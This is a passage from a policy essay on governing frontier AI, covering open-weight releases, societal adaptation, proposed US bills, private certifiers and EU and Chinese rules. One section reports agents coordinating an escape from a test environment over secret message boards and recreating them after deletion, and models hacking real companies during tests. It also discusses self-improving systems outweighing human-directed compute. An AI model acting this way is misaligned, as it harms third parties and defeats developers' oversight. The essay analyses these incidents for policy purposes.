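His proposals for governments are better suited to the problem. He would speed up the approval of new treatments and limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than limiting knowledge. Jeremy Howard, the early critic of licensing, likewise wanted to protect machines that print DNA. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI. But they are less dependable than controls on uranium, because a virus copies itself and an attacker would need very little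 to start with.

### Releasing weights behind the frontier

Even AI Frontiers, which supports open release at the frontier, concedes that removing an open-weight model's safeguards is sometimes trivially easy. It also concedes that a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release, when withdrawing the model may be impossible.

Openness can also help defenders. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair weaknesses during a security incident. Defenders who run their own model do not depend on a company's filter, such as the stricter one on Fable 5, to distinguish repairs from attacks.

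One compromise is to publish weights only for models that trail the best closed ones. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with GPT-OSS, which it released two days before the more capable GPT-5. By the time a model's weights are published, its developers know more about how people misuse models of that strength, and defenders can use better ones. AI Frontiers objects that this leaves businesses and public agencies renting their best tools from a few companies. It also argued that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, but the hacking abilities of the 2026 models have made that claim outdated.

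The value of the compromise depends on the length of the delay. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking skills. If defenders found a flaw at the start of that period and took 71 days to write a fix, they would have about four months to install it. A well-run company could manage that, but an abandoned server would stay open to attack. A new vaccine might not be ready in time. The delay also doesn't stop criminals from using closed models that are already on sale.

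### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should use it to prepare for abilities that will spread anyway.

The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later the same ability often runs on a good gaming chip. A government can keep track of whichever systems are the most advanced, because those will go on needing huge numbers of chips. But to keep terrorists from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains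 traces of uranium.

Toner suggests using the time for measures such as helping power and water companies improve their security, building the latest AI into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Short delays before open release would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do. Toner also criticises open-source advocates who argue that restrictions would fail but don't address the danger that would remain.

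Narayanan and Kapoor, who had doubted in 2023 that licensing could work for long, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted. A well-protected hospital is safer whether its attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how difficult the alternative, restricting access, can be. Controlling nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite having a scarce material to focus on.

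*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less practical as more developers build it, and also blocks useful applications. It proposed adaptation alongside these limits. Markus Anderljung, who had led the 2023 paper on licensing, was a co-author.

Markets may not pay for enough of this preparation. Suppose a $10 million security team would save each of a million businesses $100 by protecting software they all use. The total benefit is $100 million, but no business would pay for the team alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. PHP had this problem, and Whittaker notes that large technology companies do not pay for their share of its use. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme, but that access is more obviously useful for finding flaws than for employing people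 to repair them. A government can fund this work without controlling any AI company. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded the audit of PHP in 2024, and the work that followed the audit found the first signs of the flaw.

Toner acknowledges that this approach could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner also does not expect adaptation to work as well if AI itself escapes human control, because people have long experience with others misusing tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

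### Agents that attacked without being asked

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Platformer reports that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment, and had recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. A Meta model hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared.

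Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation but had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

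These cases are a problem for the balance of power because Zuckerberg expects agents with different owners to check each other. That requires each agent to do what its owner wants, and these developers could not ensure that their agents would do so even in their own tests. OpenAI's agents also cooperated with each other against their developer's instructions, but they came from a single company, so they do not show how agents built by rivals would behave. Keeping the models inside the companies did not prevent the attacks, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's warning about laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

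He thinks wide use will itself solve much of the problem, because people will not trust agents that act against their interests. If billions of people adopt and scrutinise agents, he reasons, developers must have made them trustworthy. But people can judge only the behaviour they see. Suppose a billion people each give an agent ten tasks a day, and agents do something dangerous once in 10 million tasks. Almost every user would find their agent reliable, yet there would be 1,000 dangerous acts a day. Whether society could cope would again depend on how much harm a single act could do.

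### A system that outweighs everyone else

Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could collapse. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If it ran on 1 per cent of the world's computing power, it could then do slightly more than the other 99 per cent together.

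One answer he considers is that several laboratories might reach this point at about the same time and their systems would keep each other in check, but he admits there is no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. His main answer is that people must direct a "significant majority" of all intelligence, so Meta and others should build enough data centres to serve people as well as self-improving AI.

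By his own figure, a majority of the computing power would not be nearly enough. If people directed 80 per cent of it and self-improving systems had 20 per cent, those systems would outweigh everyone else by 25 to 1. The two sides would be even only if the self-improving systems had about 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with giving them a substantial amount.

The balance could survive if improvements spread quickly. Suppose the hundredfold gain comes steadily over a year, and everyone else gets each improvement three months late. The self-improving systems would then be about 3.2 times as efficient as the rest, and with 20 per cent of the computing power they would have 44 per cent of total capability. If the same gain took three months, they would have 96 per cent.

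Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends on rivals copying improvements faster than a self-improving system can make new ones. In 2026 companies did copy each other within months. But a company with such a system would have a strong incentive to keep its improvements secret, and nothing in his proposals would make it share them. He says laboratories should watch these systems carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they see signs of harm. Competitors would then have to slow down together when each has the most to gain from continuing, and trust each other's reports about computers they cannot inspect.

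## Proposals to divide control between companies, government and outside evaluators

Independent evaluators are bodies outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit developers. Companies that hope to slow AI development together need someone to confirm what is happening on each other's computers, and independent evaluators could do this. They also appeal to people who trust neither the companies nor the state to judge frontier models alone. The plans of 2025 and 2026 differ over who appoints the evaluators and who acts when they find a problem.

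### Ball's private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that the government authorise and oversee private certifiers. Developers could choose to have a certifier check whether they met a "heightened standard of care". In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

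If a criminal used a certified company's chatbot to defraud a pensioner, she could sue the criminal but not the company. If the company's model escaped from a test and defrauded her by itself, she could sue the company, and Ball thinks few people would object. The protection from lawsuits would therefore probably not have covered the agents that attacked outside companies in 2026.

Ball compares AI to other technologies that support the whole economy, such as the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. Since intelligence is useful for almost anything, a court could call almost any misuse of AI foreseeable, and no company could pay for all the harm. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, about half the money from American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 per cent under the government's vaccine-injury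 programme.

Weil, by contrast, wanted developers to pay for harm so that they would look for better precautions. Ball's plan removes much of that incentive for certified companies, so the certifiers' standards would have to replace it. Victims of misuse would also lose the defendant most able to compensate them, though a fund like the one for vaccines could pay them instead.

Companies would join only if the protection was worth more than the cost of certification. A developer that lost $20 million a year to checks and delays would join if it otherwise expected to lose $50 million in lawsuits over misuse, but not if courts seldom held developers responsible. Ball's plan therefore works best where ordinary liability law is fairly strict.

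Ball proposes certifying whole companies, including the models they use only internally, because individual models change too fast, with updates almost weekly. Many rules based on computing power also did not account for "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He wants several certifiers, so that they can try different standards and compete on cost and methods.

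The plan is harder to apply to open-weight models. Ball acknowledges that their developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, but does not resolve the problem. If every certifier required monitoring, only closed developers would get the protection. That would be a milder form of enclosure than a ban, because anyone could still publish weights at their own legal risk.

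### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because they earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

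Ball expects this objection and says the plan includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The most basic is that certifiers would need the government's authorisation and would work under its supervision. Suppose leniency earns a certifier an extra $5 million a year, and losing its authorisation would cost it $100 million. Leniency would then lose money on average if the yearly chance of losing the authorisation exceeded 5 per cent.

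This reply assumes that officials can recognise a lax certifier, yet Ball turned to private bodies partly because he doubted that a government regulator could keep up with AI. But supervising a few certifiers is easier than testing every model. Officials could ask a second certifier to repeat some of the first one's checks, or compare how often each certifier's clients had accidents. Accident records would reveal little about rare catastrophes, because a careless certifier's clients might go years without one.

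The government could also assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a levy on the industry. They would then have no reason to please the companies they checked, but also less reason to keep their costs down.

Ball's plan protects well against concentrated power, since no single body would judge every developer and certification would be voluntary. Its main weakness on safety is that a reckless company could decline certification and release its model anyway.

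### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, would require outside checks of the largest developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and gave extra duties to those that spent the most on AI. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the threshold for a "large" developer at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up that trained a frontier model cheaply would have to report on it but would not need an annual audit.

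The bill divided the outside checks into two jobs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports it. Every large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it was following its own published safety framework. For the largest developers, a verification organisation licensed by the government would also judge whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The second check is necessary because a developer can follow an inadequate framework. If the framework covered only hacking, the developer could pass an audit even if its model helped people make biological viruses.

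Trahan's office argued for private verifiers much as Ball had, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The FAQ accompanied a June draft that would let state attorneys general see companies' confidential reports and share in enforcement, so a state could act even if federal officials ignored a violation.

*The FRONTIER Act*, the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers the development and deployment of frontier AI. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy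 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the bill for overriding state law in this way and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the new version. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews. The company's support makes the idea more likely to pass but is weak evidence that the reviews would restrain OpenAI, given the risk of regulatory capture.

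### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Two stronger proposals have followed. On 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which remains a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act.

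| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who can block a release | The government, through the Commerce Department | The government, through the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
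| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, in which companies wait to launch until officials are satisfied. A developer would at least get a formal decision, which OpenAI did not get when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

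The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before it releases them. Testing before internal use matters because a small group could use AI to help it seize power without ever releasing the model. The draft would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. Ball's exemption concerns deliberate misuse by customers, so a single law could contain both rules.

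The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could therefore prevent a company from handing all its AI research to AI. In Gan's race model, a speed limit on every company cut the risk far more than one company's restraint did, but an American limit would not bind Chinese developers.

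The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until September 2028. By then, if open-weight developers keep their present pace, anyone could download models much stronger than those that prompted the law.

### Appeals and publication

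A company that thought Commerce had wrongly blocked its model could normally go to court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, judges can overturn a final decision that is arbitrary or exceeds an agency's powers, unless Congress has ruled out such challenges. The SAFE AI Act would also provide "due process", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

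Court appeals against Commerce's decisions mostly help developers. Courts are reluctant to review an agency's choice not to act, so people who thought Commerce had ignored a dangerous model would have a much weaker case than a company whose model it had blocked. Appeals are also slow. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first court order against the Pentagon, which is longer than the government kept Fable 5 off the market. A legal deadline for each model review would help companies more than a right to sue over a delay of a few weeks.

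The July version of the FRONTIER Act required transparency reports on new models and made large developers publish their safety frameworks. The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks, along with incident reports and greater transparency. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written before the MONITOR Act, favoured independent monitors inside companies who would report risks and "ensure transparency".

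Published frameworks would let outsiders compare the companies' promises, which they cannot do with the White House's unpublished August framework. Outsiders would also need the evaluators' findings to know whether companies had kept those promises. Evaluators could publish their conclusions without details that would help an attacker.

### Which fear each proposal addresses

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. The SAFE AI Act includes such standards, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not. Under the July version, Commerce would have intervened only against an imminent catastrophic risk, so a model that was carelessly developed but posed no such risk might have reached the public.

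The SAFE AI Act would also give a single government department more power than the other proposals would. Commerce officials would write the standards, test the models and decide whether to block them. The same department issued the directive that cut off every customer's access to Fable 5. Private lawsuits and state laws would still limit the companies if Commerce was too lenient, but they would do little to stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. A developer would need the courts or Congress to stop that.

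The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave the testing to independent evaluators, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted to block a safe model might have to explain why the evaluators were wrong. This protection depends on the evaluators being independent of the government as well as the companies. If officials can revoke an evaluator's licence whenever they dislike its conclusions, its evidence will do little to restrain them.

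### Leicht's case for spreading authority

Leicht expects the government to gain more control over AI whatever its critics do. In *Locked Down*, he therefore asks how to keep that control from being concentrated in the White House and the intelligence agencies. He would divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators.

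Leicht's main reason for keeping civilian agencies involved is secrecy. Once information about AI becomes classified, intelligence officials can say that only they have the knowledge and security to make decisions, and nobody without a clearance can test that claim. Their role then justifies more secrecy. CAISI had seemed close to being shut down, but officials brought it back when they needed its testers. He takes this as evidence that a capable civilian body can keep its place even when officials are alarmed.

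He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work on military AI, and an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. That agency can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines. A similar body could establish what happened in an AI incident without gaining control over the companies, and its findings would also be available outside the intelligence agencies.

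Leicht would rather Congress pass a modest law soon than a better one later, because laws written during an emergency often give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks. He thought the July FRONTIER Act was the best available option. Waiting has since produced a version that leaves stronger state laws alone, but it has also lost the bill its formal Republican sponsor.

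Leicht thinks independent evaluators have the most expertise outside the AI companies. After OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, took on the investigation. If evaluators grow faster than the government's own testing staff, officials will find it harder to argue that testing belongs in a secret agency. People worried about safety and people worried about slow progress could both support this growth, since neither group trusts the security agencies to judge AI well.

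Expertise alone may not protect the evaluators' role, because developers can refuse them access to unreleased models and the government could classify what they find. A law that guaranteed them access and let them publish their conclusions would protect that role better. Leicht does not claim that these measures would stop a government determined to take control. He hopes mainly to make officials less eager to try.

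### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has instead given the lead to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach to advanced AI. Its remit includes the incident-reporting system that Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to build.

The force has also adopted part of the outside-evaluator idea. It has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Six companies had already promised audits in the White House accord of September, and they must now keep that promise within weeks. Most of the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would take a year and a half to apply.

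If the auditors are competent, the force may therefore do more about unsafe models in the short term than any of the three proposals. But Congress has not said what they must check, who may read their reports or what happens when a model fails. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, which again gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. If Clayton's officials receive the results in secret, they will know more about every leading developer than Congress, the courts or the companies' rivals do. This is especially worrying for Anthropic because Michael, who has a role in the force, wrote the memo that justified the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

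A president can quickly create or end a task force like this. The next administration could drop the audits, and this one could extend them to open-weight developers without asking Congress.

### China's control without ownership

Most of China's leading AI laboratories are private companies, but they have limited independence from the state. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The chatbots' answers must also uphold "core socialist values". The government can keep a service off the Chinese market even if it owns no part of the company.

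Sometimes the state also takes a very small stake in a company. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, a large AI developer that owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's far larger stake in Intel did not include a board seat.

These powers could stop a dangerous Chinese chatbot, but the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not models that a company uses only for its own research. Regulators also cannot use the rules to recall model weights that a company has already published.

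Private ownership limits a government only where the owners can safely refuse its demands, and the Chinese system offers little protection against unchecked power. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, win one of its two cases and criticise the government in public. A Chinese company in a similar dispute could not count on independent judges or a free press.

### The European Union's powers

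The EU changed its draft AI Act to cover models like ChatGPT while the United States was still debating licences, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. The final law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

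The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before officials had tested it. The law also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is a serious gap after a year in which several models attacked real companies during tests. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of this work because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

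Under the Act, the Commission can investigate a company, decide that it broke the rules and fine it. But the Commission has to follow a published law, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A panel of independent scientists can also warn it about a risky model, so it does not have to rely on companies or officials to raise concerns. The Commission has no army or intelligence service that might want a model for its own use, as the Pentagon and the NSA might.
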